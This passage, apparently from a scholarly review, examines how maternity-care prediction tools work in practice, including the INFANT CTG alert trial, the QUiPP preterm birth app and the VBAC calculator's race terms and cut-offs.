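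The most direct evidence comes from women whose care involved Tommy's tool. Carter and colleagues had survey answers from 1,169 of them and spoke to 24 in interviews or focus groups. One woman described hearing her result: "when she said I was high risk I came out and I cried". She felt nobody had properly explained the reasons and wished she knew them. Most women with a low-risk result found it reassuring, but some who had had complications before were unsettled to learn that they would not get the extra scans they had expected.

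The woman who cried was asking the same question as Bjerring and Busch's imaginary patient Mary, who wants to know why her own risk is high. The model's complexity was probably not the obstacle to answering her, since the tool's placental assessment uses the Fetal Medicine Foundation's algorithm, whose inputs are familiar to midwives. With suitable training and display, a midwife could say which inputs had raised the estimate, as long as she added that they may not be the cause and that the woman had not necessarily done anything wrong.

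The developers responded by adding a screen that staff can show to women. It begins with the care on offer instead of a red, amber or green label. For example, a woman might read that she will have extra scans so that staff can monitor her baby's growth. This may well be less frightening, but the screen doesn't explain why she is at high risk.

How women receive the explanation matters too. About 42% of those who answered could not remember the result of their preterm birth assessment, or having had one. Women may forget what a midwife explains at a crowded first appointment, so they would need somewhere to read it again. About a third of the women emailed took part, and none were non-English speakers, who might find a spoken explanation even harder to remember. Carter and colleagues don't say how many women were distressed by their result, so we can't tell from one vivid account whether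 that reaction was common.

### Where midwives, obstetricians and women disagree

Dlugatch and colleagues say little about how their five midwives differed from the eight obstetricians. The differences are clearer in the discussions of Fit4Labour, where midwives saw the score as a way of getting a doctor to come. One said that she would feel "more confident having documentation" that she needed urgent help, and another that the tool helped her put her unhappiness with a trace into words. An unexplained number may be good enough for this purpose, because the threshold for calling an obstetrician is so low. But if a midwife is worried and the screen is green, the number could give a busy doctor a new reason not to come. The four invented cases were not designed to test that.

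Doctors put more emphasis on keeping the final decision and on advising women. "We are not informing patients of their real risks because we don't know," one Oxford doctor said. The two professions had different stakes in Tommy's tool from the start. A staff member at one hospital recalled it as "something that the obstetricians wanted to do", while much of the extra work fell to community midwives.

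Clinicians also had views on how women would react to these tools, but nobody in these studies checked those views with women. Several OxSys interviewees expected patients to care more than they themselves did about whether a company had built the tool. One thought it would be easier to persuade women to accept a program developed at a British university with women like them. Dlugatch and colleagues cite surveys in which the public preferred AI from the public sector, but the respondents were not women in labour.

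The clinicians who tried Fit4Labour disagreed about what women would do if they knew their risk. Some predicted more requests for caesareans. Staff in Buckinghamshire expected fewer, because the figures might correct a belief, spread on social media, that a caesarean is always safer. Which group is right probably depends on how high the risks turn out to be. If Begley and colleagues are right that clinicians have a duty of care for a woman's knowledge, the prospect of more requests would not justify withholding a well-founded estimate from her.

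## Randomised trials of decision support in labour and pregnancy

Researchers can find out whether computed risks lead to more or fewer caesareans by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides which women's carers see the program. The two groups of women otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference in outcomes must come from the program and how staff used it. This comparison also avoids the treatment paradox.

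Brocklehurst and colleagues ran INFANT, the largest randomised trial of decision support in labour, at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013.

### How the INFANT software read a trace

All 24 units already used Guardian, a bedside computer from K2 Medical Systems that displays the CTG and the labour notes without interpreting them. The INFANT software runs on Guardian. It measures the features a midwife looks for (the baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations and contractions), checks signal quality and displays the results. If the overall pattern is abnormal, it shows a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for moderate or red for severe, but it does not recommend what to do.

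According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the software uses numerical algorithms and neural networks to extract features from the trace, then applies more than 400 rules to interpret them and assign a colour. The trial protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), calls this a "rule-based expert system", a program that applies rules its developers wrote to capture expert judgement. The colour did not come from a model fitted to cord pH or any other outcome.

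The sources conflict on whether the software used anything besides the trace. O'Sullivan and colleagues list cervical dilation, pain relief and meconium among its inputs, and the protocol mentions the clinical history. But Brocklehurst and colleagues write that the alerts did not take into account the length of labour, its progress or the presence of meconium. NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, agrees. Perhaps the developers' earlier research system used clinical details and the trial version did not.

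INFANT therefore tested software that imitated expert grading but did not tire. The trial provides no evidence on whether a model fitted to outcomes could detect warning signs that no expert has written into a rule. Its findings about what happens after an alert are more relevant to learned models, since staff have to respond to those models' alerts too. Opacity is unlikely to be the main explanation for the trial's result, because staff could see the features that the software had measured.

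Before the trial, the developers had found in three studies of recorded labours that the software read traces as well as expert obstetricians and did better than routine care. In labours that had ended in a stillbirth, it flagged the need for delivery more than two hours before the experts did and more than six hours before staff had acted. Brocklehurst thought it reasonable to expect fewer deaths and injuries if midwives and doctors had the software at the bedside.

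### The results of INFANT

Women could take part if they were at least 35 weeks pregnant with one baby or twins, staff had decided they needed continuous CTG, and the baby had no known major abnormality. Guardian randomly assigned 47,062 women to have the alerts switched on or off. Brocklehurst and colleagues analysed 46,042 of them and excluded the rest, mostly because consent forms were missing or incomplete. Staff knew which group each woman was in.

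A "poor outcome" meant a stillbirth during labour, a death within 28 days of birth, moderate or severe encephalopathy (a newborn brain disorder, defined here as one that needed cooling treatment), or a stay of at least two days in the neonatal unit with signs that the baby had been in poor condition at birth.

| | With alerts | Without alerts | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 23,263 | 23,351 | |
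| Any poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Stillbirth or newborn death | 7 | 6 | |
| Moderate or severe encephalopathy | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (0.46 to 1.61) |
| Neonatal unit stay | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.29) |
| Caesarean | 24.4% | 23.8% | |
| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.16) |

(The last interval is a 99% one, which allows for the large number of comparisons. The others are 95% intervals.)

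The alerts did not improve the children's development at age two. Parents of 6,707 children filled in a developmental questionnaire, and the average scores were 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without.

The main result makes it unlikely that the alerts prevented more than about 18% of poor outcomes. It is less conclusive about the most serious ones, deaths and encephalopathy, because 291 of the 343 poor outcomes were neonatal unit stays. There were 25 deaths or cases of encephalopathy with alerts and 27 without, a ratio of 0.93 with a rough 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.60, so the trial could have missed a 40% reduction in these outcomes.

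The alerts did change what staff did. When the alerts were on, about 8 more women in every 1,000 had fetal blood sampling, which tests the acidity of blood taken from the baby's scalp. Yellow alerts were less frequent in this group, at 0.35 an hour compared with 0.40 in the other group, whose traces the software analysed after the trial. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to a yellow alert by turning down the oxytocin, which would have prevented further alerts, but they have no direct evidence for this.

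Some people had worried that midwives would rely on the software and leave women unattended. Brocklehurst and colleagues counted how often staff signed entries on Guardian with a thumbprint, as a rough measure of staff presence. The rate was about 4.2 an hour in both groups.

Nearly 98% of women had at least one alert, and a typical labour had nine. Three-quarters of women had a yellow alert and 11% had a red one. Even if every poor outcome in the group with alerts had followed a red alert, only about 7% of the 2,335 women with red alerts would have had a poor outcome. A 7% risk would justify calling an obstetrician, on the illustrative 2% threshold used earlier, but it would be a weak reason to operate.

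### Four links between a trace and a healthy baby

An alert prevents an injury only if the monitor picks up the right signal, someone recognises the danger, staff act in time, and their intervention works.

| Link | What has to happen | What INFANT revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signal | The monitor records the baby's heart rate | The mother's own pulse had triggered 27% of the red alerts that an expert checked |
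| Recognition | The software or a clinician notices that the trace is abnormal | Reviewers found the software's reading completely valid in 24 of 71 labours with a bad outcome |
| Timely action | Staff respond before the baby is injured | The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups |
| Effective action | The response prevents the injury | The trial did not compare different responses |

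The figure of 27% comes from 473 readable traces, for which one investigator judged whether the last red alert was valid. The alert was valid in 58% of the traces. Besides the alerts caused by the mother's pulse, 8% arose because the software misclassified accelerations, which are usually a healthy sign.

The 71 labours are those in which the baby had a poor outcome and acidic cord blood. Panels that each included an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the notes. They found suboptimal care likely to have affected the outcome in 27 cases (38%), 14 of the 35 with alerts and 13 of the 36 without. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that in most of these cases staff had recognised the abnormal trace but then failed to manage it properly. This contradicted the trial's premise that poor care comes largely from misreading traces.

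In a follow-up paper, *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018) found that the software had often misread these 71 traces. They rated its reading 6 or lower out of 10 in 28 cases, mostly because it had missed decelerations, reduced variability or contractions that came too often. They also found substandard care in 45 cases, presumably because they counted lapses that had not affected the outcome. The misreadings make it hard to accept O'Sullivan and colleagues' description of the software as effective at detecting abnormal traces for the labours in which detection mattered most.

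INFANT randomised help with recognition and left the other links as they were. The result shows that adding this help to ordinary care did not clearly improve outcomes, but not which link was to blame. The timing does give a clue. If visible red alerts had made staff hurry, births should have followed them sooner in the group with alerts, and they did not. (Some of the delay was harmless, since a red alert caused by the mother's pulse is no reason to deliver the baby.)

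In the group without alerts, better care might have changed the outcome for 13 of the 36 babies reviewed, or 36%. As a rough estimate, if staff had overlooked the trace in half of those cases, the software would have flagged 60% of the overlooked traces, and the response would then have been prompt and successful 80% of the time, the alerts would prevent 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 9%, of poor outcomes. That is about 15 babies among 23,000, which is compatible with the trial's confidence interval. Brocklehurst and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of poor outcomes, a larger reduction than even perfect care might have achieved if the reviewed cases were typical.

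### Explanations for the result

The same midwives and doctors looked after women in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts and read traces better when the alerts were off. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* calls the results "questionable" for this reason. It also mentions a possible Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know researchers are observing them.

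Brocklehurst and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns and would not improve with exposure, so the alerts should still have helped them. They added that the differences in blood sampling and yellow alerts suggest that care in the two groups had not become identical. This reply is reasonable, but partial learning could still have hidden a benefit. If the alerts prevented 20% of poor outcomes and staff carried half of that improvement over to the other women, the risk ratio would be 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89, well inside the interval.

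Assigning whole hospitals to use or not use the software would have prevented most of this learning, but at a high price. Women in the same hospital tend to have similar care and outcomes, so each one adds less information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of women per hospital and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a hospital. INFANT had about 1,900 women per unit. Even if ρ were only 0.001, the factor would be 2.9, and 46,000 women would provide about as much information as 16,000 randomised individually.

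Another explanation is that staff needed training in how to respond to abnormal traces. The trial team taught them to use the software but gave no extra training in managing an abnormal trace, and most British units did not test individual competence. Brocklehurst's protocol describes an earlier study of babies with low Apgar scores, in which the share who had received substandard care fell from 74% to 23% after the hospital introduced regular audits. The share rose to 32% over the next year, then dropped to 9% once training in reading CTGs became compulsory. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Brocklehurst thought such intensive training was too hard to sustain, which was part of the case for software. In *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (2018), written after the trial, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues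 called for better training in responding to abnormal traces.

AIMS, a British charity that campaigns on maternity care, doubts that more technology is the answer. It suggests more midwives, with better training and support, or a return to continuity of care, in which a woman sees the same midwife throughout. INFANT tested none of these, so its result doesn't show that they would do better.

The fault may also lie in the CTG itself. Dagustun (2017), in *Monitoring babies during labour*, reports that Brocklehurst suggested at a study day that people's belief in the power of continuous monitoring might be mistaken. Speakers also suggested that changes in the heart rate may sometimes reflect damage that has already happened, in which case even a perfect reading would come too late to prevent it. In a commentary on the trial, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) want researchers to record the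 baby's heartbeat in finer detail and to measure brain activity during labour. Two of them have patent interests in such methods, and the commentary presents no evidence that the methods improve outcomes.

The misread traces and the unchanged timing of births are the best-supported explanations, because both rest on observations from the trial. A program that learned to recognise danger better than INFANT's rules could correct the misreadings, but this alone would not change what staff did after an alert. In the 2026 experiment on reading CTGs, clinicians often overruled a model that was more accurate than they were.

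### Two smaller trials of computerised CTG reading

O'Sullivan and colleagues found only two other randomised trials that compared computer-assisted reading of the CTG with ordinary reading. One tested Omniview-SisPorto, a program that sorts traces into four classes based on an international guideline and alerts staff to worrying ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues report 7,320 participants, while Brocklehurst and colleagues report 7,730 for what appears to be the same trial. Acidosis and obstetric interventions were slightly less common with the program, but neither difference was statistically significant. Acidosis was very rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

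The other trial, of a system called qCTG, had 720 participants and a more hopeful result. The system scores a trace from 0 to 6 on each of three aspects (the heart rate, its tiny fluctuations and the decelerations) and adds up the scores. Babies in the qCTG group had less oxygen shortage and acidaemia, and their mothers had fewer caesareans and forceps births. But small trials often produce large effects by chance, and O'Sullivan and colleagues want a larger trial before anyone relies on this result.

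### A preterm birth app with an AUC of 0.90

INFANT left staff to decide how to respond to an alert, whereas the trial of an app called QUiPP attached a recommended action to the predicted risk. The QUiPP trial concerned women with contractions or abdominal pain between 23 and 34 weeks of pregnancy. Most women with these symptoms will not give birth soon, but those who are about to may need a hospital bed, steroids to mature the baby's lungs, and a transfer to a hospital with intensive care for newborns.

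To use the QUiPP app, a midwife or doctor enters the length of the pregnancy, any earlier preterm birth or late miscarriage, and either the length of the cervix or the level of fetal fibronectin, a protein measured with a vaginal swab. The app returns the chance of birth within one, two and four weeks. In *Evaluating the use of the QUiPP app and its impact* (Watson, Carlisle and colleagues, 2021), clinicians were advised to admit and treat a woman if her risk of giving birth within seven days was above 5%.

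Watson and colleagues randomised 13 English maternity units, six to the app and seven to their usual care. They counted management as unnecessary mainly when staff admitted a woman who did not give birth within seven days, or sent home one who did. They also counted unneeded or mistimed transfers.

| | Units with the app | Units without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary management | 84 of 741 (11.3%) | 126 of 1,094 (11.5%) |
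| Admitted, no birth within 7 days | 79 | 118 |
| Sent home, birth within 7 days | 3 | 5 |

The odds ratio was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.42. Yet the app predicted birth within seven days very well, with an AUC of 0.90 when Watson and colleagues tested it on women from all 13 units. The fibronectin level alone also had an AUC of 0.90, so the other inputs hardly improved the ranking.

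The app changed so little partly because most units without it already used fibronectin tests, even though the English guideline at the time advised treating every woman before 30 weeks without a test. Watson and colleagues had expected unnecessary admissions to fall from 25% to 10%, but the rate in the comparison units was already 10.8%. In the units with the app, 27% of women did not have their risk calculated at every visit. The two hospitals most active in research were also both assigned by chance to the comparison group.

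Watson and colleagues calculated that if staff had always followed the 5% rule, wrong admissions and discharges would have fallen to 7.4% of visits, compared with 9.9% in the other units. This difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.72, 0.45 to 1.16).

That comparison counts a wrong admission and a wrong discharge as equally bad, which is inconsistent with the rule's 5% threshold. Under the treatment threshold formula, 5% makes sense only if the benefit of treating a woman who will give birth is 19 times the harm of treating one who won't. When a wrong discharge is given 19 times the weight of a wrong admission, following the rule scores worse than the other units' practice.

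| | Rule always followed (578 visits) | Units without the app (1,351 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong admissions | 39 | 129 |
| Wrong discharges | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted harm | 39 + 19 × 4 = 115 | 129 + 19 × 5 = 224 |
| Harm per 100 visits | 19.9 | 16.6 |

The reversal is based on nine wrong discharges, far too few to show that the rule is harmful. But the reversal does show that the apparent advantage depends on how much weight one gives each of the two mistakes. At a 5% threshold, most of the women whom staff rightly admit will still be pregnant a week later, and the trial's main measure counts all of those admissions as unnecessary.

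The result for steroid timing is more promising. Steroids help most when the mother receives them in the week before the birth. Among babies born before 36 weeks, 24 of 87 (28%) had steroids at the right time in units with the app, compared with 24 of 117 (21%) in units without it. The trial was too small to test this difference properly.

A lower predicted risk might also reassure women. *Effects of digital health interventions in women with high-risk pregnancies*, a review that covers two studies of QUiPP, reports that women's anxiety fell between the start and end of the assessment. However, neither anxiety nor uncertainty about what to decide fell significantly among women who knew that the app was part of their care.

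### When acting on a warning does harm

A warning system can increase interventions without clearly improving outcomes. *Awareness of fetal movements and care package to reduce fetal mortality (AFFIRM)* reports a trial of a care package that treated a reduction in the baby's movements as a warning sign. The package was not a prediction model, but it raises the same problem of false alarms. Hospitals adopted it one after another in random order, so that researchers could compare care before and after the change.

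The AFFIRM package had no significant effect on stillbirths, but these are rare enough that the trial might have missed a benefit. It led to more inductions and caesareans, and more babies spent over 48 hours in a neonatal unit. The AFFIRM paper explains that the only way to prevent a stillbirth once a baby seems to be in trouble is to deliver it, so a test with more than a negligible number of false positives will probably cause unneeded deliveries. A better model would cause fewer unneeded deliveries for each stillbirth prevented, but staff would still have to decide how many inductions they would accept to prevent one stillbirth.

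### What a trial can justify

Studies of old recordings suggested that the INFANT software would signal the need for delivery hours earlier than staff had, and in the QUiPP trial an AUC of 0.90 was compatible with no change in care. An accuracy study can justify a midwife in believing that one woman's risk is higher than another's, but not a hospital in expecting fewer injured babies once staff see the predictions. That outcome also depends on what staff would have noticed anyway, what they do next and whether it works. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of these factors, including any harm from false alarms. The difference between the two kinds of study parallels Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing a prediction and acting on it, although a trial tests a general policy of using a tool, not the decision for one woman.

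INFANT's results don't justify ignoring a red alert. Everyone in the trial could see the trace, so the trial compared alerts plus ordinary care with ordinary care alone. A midwife who sees a red alert still has good reason to check the trace and call for help if it looks bad, but she has no evidence that a ward with the alerts is safer than one without them. NIHR concluded that maternity units should look for other ways to improve how staff recognise and respond to problems, instead of investing in such a system.

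Trials are also poor at detecting modest benefits. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in poor outcomes, from 7 to 6.3 per 1,000 births, researchers would need about 570,000 women, twelve times as many as in INFANT. About 700,000 babies are born each year in England and Wales, and about 60% of women in labour meet the criteria for continuous CTG, so the trial would have to enrol all of these women for about 16 months. By then the developers of a learned model would probably have retrained it, so the hospitals would be using a version the trial had not tested.

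## Observation of tools in routine use: the VBAC calculator and others

Hospitals adopt many prediction tools without running a trial like INFANT, so researchers have to work out the tools' effects afterwards from interviews, surveys and birth records. One of the fullest records in maternity care concerns an American calculator for VBAC, a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. Clinicians, patients and philosophers have argued about the calculator for years, even though it is a very simple model, a logistic regression with six inputs and a publicly available formula.

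### A calculator for the first appointment

A woman who has had one caesarean can usually plan another or try to give birth vaginally. A vaginal birth means a faster recovery and fewer complications in later pregnancies. But if the labour ends in an unplanned caesarean, complications are more likely than after a planned one. The scar on her womb can also tear during labour, which is rare but dangerous. *Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Ebell, 2007) gives the risk of a baby dying from such a tear as 1.5 in 10,000 births, and the risk of a woman losing her womb as 4.8 in 10,000.

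William Grobman and colleagues introduced the calculator in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007). They fitted it to the records of 7,660 women at 19 American academic hospitals who had tried labour after one caesarean. At the first antenatal appointment, a midwife or doctor enters the woman's age, her body mass index (BMI), her race or ethnicity, whether she has ever given birth vaginally, whether she has done so since the caesarean, and whether the caesarean was done because labour had stalled. The calculator gives her chance of a vaginal birth if she tries labour.

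VBAC had already become less common in American hospitals by then. Ebell reports that the rate fell from 28% in 1996 to 9.2% in 2004, partly because of worries that the uterine scar would tear, so the calculator cannot have caused that fall.

### One woman's score

The calculator uses the logistic formula introduced earlier. Rawashdeh, Aljalodi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Grobman model for successful vaginal birth after cesarean section*, print the 2007 weights, leaving out those for race:

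w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI + 0.888 (any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 (a vaginal birth since the caesarean) − 0.632 (caesarean for a stalled labour)

chance of vaginal birth = 1 / (1 + e^−w)

For a white woman of 30 with a BMI of 25, who has never given birth vaginally and had her caesarean because the baby was breech, w is 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.500 = 1.096, which gives a 75% chance of vaginal birth.

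The paper version of the calculator, on which clinicians add up points, shows how large the race terms are. According to Medical Algorithms' *Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Calculator*, it subtracts 0.391 points for each year of age. This is ten times the weight of age in the formula, so ten points equal one unit of w. A woman gets 7 points for not being African-American and another 7 for not being Hispanic. If the woman in the example were Black or Hispanic, she would lose 7 points, and her w would fall to about 0.4 and her chance to 60%. She would lose as much if she were 18 years older, and slightly less if her first labour had stalled.

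A later version, for use when a woman arrives at the hospital to give birth, adds details such as how far the cervix has opened. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2009) publish its full formula in *Does Information Available at Admission for Delivery Improve Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean*, with weights of −0.460 for African-American women and −0.761 for Hispanic women. They calculate a 46% chance of vaginal birth for the same white woman if she reaches 40 weeks and her labour has to be induced.

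| The same woman | First appointment (2007 version) | On admission (2009 version) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 75% | 46% |
| Black | about 60% | 35% |
| Hispanic | about 60% | 29% |

(Her chance falls so far between the two columns partly because the example has her BMI rise from 25 to 40 during the pregnancy, which would be extraordinary. With a BMI of 30 on admission, the white woman's chance would be 57%.)

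### The dispute over the race terms

The argument for including the race and ethnicity terms was that they fitted the data. Among the 9,616 women in the 2009 analysis, the odds of a vaginal birth were 37% lower for Black women and 53% lower for Latina women than for white women with similar histories. Neither difference was plausibly due to chance. A model that ignores a real difference gives some women the wrong odds, and too high an estimate might encourage a woman to try a labour that ends in an unplanned caesarean, which is more dangerous than a planned one.

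Critics replied that a good fit does not explain the difference. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* summarises a warning from Vyas and colleagues that such a term treats a social category as a biological one, when race stands in for the effects of racism. The philosopher Zinhle Mncube develops the point in *Race, Risk, and the VBAC Calculator* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. Black women might have fewer vaginal births because they go to worse hospitals, have less support in labour or meet biased staff. The calculator attributes the difference to the woman herself, and clinicians can use it without asking which explanation is right.

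If obstetricians at the 19 hospitals tended to turn to caesarean an hour sooner when the woman in labour was Black, the race term would accurately predict what obstetricians do. A midwife who told a Black woman that her chance of a vaginal birth was 60% would be describing how the hospital was likely to treat her, but the woman would naturally take the figure as a fact about her body. More generally, treatment shapes the outcomes from which a model learns. The weight of −0.460 would be the same whether it came from impatient staff or from something physical, so publishing it could not show which was the cause.

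Mncube also objects that the calculator lowers a Black woman's estimate before she has said anything about her history or her wishes. Age and BMI can also lower a woman's estimate before she has spoken, and few people mind. The objection therefore holds only when combined with the earlier one, that race in American medical records does not reliably track any bodily mechanism relevant to labour.

### The calculator without race

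In 2021 the developers replaced the calculator with one that omits race and ethnicity. Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) report that the new version has the same AUC as the old one, 0.75, and excellent calibration. The developers revised the admission version in 2023. Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) mention the concern that race terms present race as biological and perpetuate health disparities.

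The equal AUC shows that the developers could do without the race terms, but it doesn't show that those terms carried no information, because other inputs changed too. According to Medical Algorithms' *Model of Grobman et al for Predicting Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*, the new inputs include height and weight separately, and treatment for long-term high blood pressure. An AUC also doesn't show whether predictions are accurate within each group. If women in two equally large groups had real chances of 75% and 60%, a model that gave everyone 67.5% would be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 7.5 percentage points for every woman.

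Studies from other countries can't settle this, although *Understanding Clinician Knowledge* takes foreign versions of the calculator without race as evidence that race was insignificant. In Jordan, Rawashdeh and colleagues left race out because most of their patients had the same background. Misgan, Gedefaw and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model*, did the same in Ethiopia. Data from a population with little racial variation can't test a term for racial differences in the United States.

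Bias could also return through the remaining inputs. Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Racism*, point out that Black and Hispanic women may have more unnecessary first caesareans, while the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as necessary. The new formula subtracts 0.597 for a caesarean after a stalled labour, enough to lower a 75% chance to 62%. If an obstetrician gave up too early and wrote "arrest of dilation" in the notes, that judgement would lower the woman's score in her next pregnancy. In Begley and colleagues' terms, this would be an inherited defeater.

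The old formula also remained in use after the revision. Omni Calculator's *VBAC Calculator (Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Section)*, a public website, still had a field for ethnicity in mid-2025.

### From a percentage to a cut-off

The developers did not propose a minimum score. Grobman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there is "no one right answer" to whether a woman should try labour, because the answer depends on how she weighs the risks and benefits. The calculator's official page, the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, tells users not to base a decision on the calculator alone.

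Rubashkin and colleagues studied how clinicians used the calculator in 2019 and 2020, shortly before the revision. They interviewed 12 obstetricians, 5 midwives and 31 pregnant or recently pregnant women across four American sites, and recorded 14 antenatal appointments. An obstetrician at one site described the policy as a caesarean for any woman who scored below 63%, while women who scored higher could be offered a VBAC. Under this policy, the 30-year-old in the worked example could have been offered a VBAC if she was white (75%), but would have been assigned a caesarean if she was Black or Hispanic (60%).

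A cut-off has some medical basis. Rubashkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which, among women with scores below 60%, those who tried labour had twice as many complications as those who planned a caesarean. But they say the absolute risks are small and the comparison needs repeating with a model that leaves out race.

Even a perfectly accurate score would not justify one cut-off for everyone, because a ward that applies one decides for women how much each outcome matters. Let *B* be what a woman gains from a vaginal birth compared with a planned caesarean, and *H* what she loses if labour ends in an unplanned one. By the treatment threshold formula, labour is worth trying when her chance of a vaginal birth is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). A cut-off of 63% is right for a woman who minds an unplanned caesarean 1.7 times as much as she values a vaginal birth. If she values a vaginal birth twice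 as much as she minds an unplanned caesarean, perhaps because she wants several more children, her threshold is 33%.

Midwives often had little say in the use of the VBAC calculator. Rubashkin and colleagues cite a national survey of American nurse-midwives, in which 40% said that the physicians they worked with required the calculator. Another 21% reported the use of cut-offs to forbid or discourage VBAC. Such policies are hard to reconcile with the position of the American College of Nurse-Midwives, whose *Care of the Pregnant Person with a History of Cesarean Birth* (2025) says that women have a right to safe and accessible options, including VBAC, and bases the decision on their preferences as well as the risks.

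Some staff worked around the rules. A Black woman whom Rubashkin and colleagues call Destiny had a score of 12%, but her obstetrician talked the options through with her at length and supported her wish to try. When she came in to be induced, the obstetrician on call objected that she had not had proper counselling, and her own obstetrician had to defend the plan. Destiny gave birth vaginally. (Her case doesn't show that the score was wrong, since about one in eight women with a chance of 12% should succeed.)

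Another woman, Beatriz, had a Hispanic mother and a white father. Her obstetrician suggested entering her as white, which gave 56% instead of 40%. Beatriz was furious that a supposedly scientific result could depend on how she looked. Her hospital used a cut-off, which Rubashkin and colleagues don't report. Even 56% would have been too low under the 63% policy.

*Automating Racism* concludes that the calculator led to fewer attempts at VBAC among Black and Hispanic women. The interviews make it believable that this happened to some women, but they can't show how many. Only 31 women took part, and 28 of them lived in Northern California, where the two hospitals in the study did not use cut-offs. The study also included no comparison with women whose carers had no calculator.

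### How a percentage changes advice

A survey in Indiana comes closer to measuring the effect of the calculator's estimate. Jeffries, Falcone-Wharton and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Impact of the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Risk Calculator Estimation*, gave 85 clinicians, three of them midwives, descriptions of five women and asked whether they would recommend labour, or agree to it if the woman asked. The clinicians then answered the same questions about five percentages, not knowing that these were the calculator's results for the same women.

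| Calculated chance | Would recommend labour: from the description | From the percentage | Would agree to labour: from the description | From the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 41.7% | 3.6% | 84.7% | 53.6% |
| 38.2% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| 56.9% | 84.7% | 66.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| 77.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| 96.6% | 89.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

In a questionnaire at a conference, clinicians were far less willing to support labour after a caesarean when shown a low percentage than when shown the description behind it. At the lowest score, nearly half said they would refuse a woman who asked to try. Only 21% of the clinicians had ever used the calculator. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, where they would see the woman as well as her score, and their answers may differ from what they do in a clinic.

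Jeffries and colleagues interpret the gap as over-optimism, because most clinicians guessed a higher chance than the calculator did for every woman except the one it scored at 96.6%. They suggest that clinicians may have a duty to recommend against labour when it is likely to fail. But they compared the guesses with the calculator's scores, not with actual births, so their conclusion depends on whether low scores are accurate.

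### Are low scores accurate?

In *Validation of a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*, Maykin, Mularz and colleagues (2017) applied the original calculator to 568 women who had tried labour at a Los Angeles university hospital.

| Predicted chance | Women | Average prediction | Gave birth vaginally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 30 | 29% | 57% |
| 35% to 65% | 229 | 52% | 61% |
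| Above 65% | 309 | 79% | 79% |

Women with the lowest scores gave birth vaginally at about twice the predicted rate, and 28 of those 30 women were Latina or Black. With only 30 women, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 75%, but even 39% is well above the prediction. Across the hospital, 70% of Latina women and 73% of white women gave birth vaginally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for Black women was 61%, but there were only 31 of them, too few to show whether the old race term was right for them.

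The 30 women may not have been typical of everyone with a low score. They had chosen labour, and their carers had agreed to it, perhaps for good reasons that the calculator leaves out. Rubashkin and colleagues name midwifery care as one omitted factor that could make vaginal birth more likely. In Los Angeles, however, the rate of vaginal birth was about the same for women whose main carer was a midwife (70%) as for the others (71%).

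The calculator performed differently at other hospitals. *Validation of the prediction model for success of vaginal birth*, an American study, found it accurate when the predicted chance of success was below 50% but too optimistic above that, where success rates were 10 to 20% lower than predicted. The AUC was 0.70 in that study, 0.75 in Ethiopia and 0.65 in Jordan. In Jordan, 84% of the women who tried labour gave birth vaginally, compared with an average prediction of 80%.

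These studies include hardly any women with low scores. Of the 714 women in Jordan, 6 had a predicted chance of 40% or less, and of the 268 in Ethiopia, 13 scored below 60%. Only about a fifth of eligible Jordanian women tried labour, and Rawashdeh and colleagues suspect that clinicians encouraged only those with good prospects. Researchers know least about labour in women near or below a cut-off, for whom scores matter most.

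### How a low score can fulfil itself

A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's response to it helps to make it come true. Suppose 100 women each have a score of 29%, but their real chance of a vaginal birth if they labour is 57%, as it was in Los Angeles. A hospital with a cut-off books 90 of them for a caesarean. Of the ten who insist on labour, six give birth vaginally. The records show six vaginal births among 100 low-scoring women, and staff could easily conclude that 29% was too high.

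A careful auditor would count only the ten women who tried. Six out of ten is well above 29%, but with so few women the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the score was right. A hospital that applied its cut-off more strictly would take longer to discover that the cut-off rests on a mistake, because fewer women would try.

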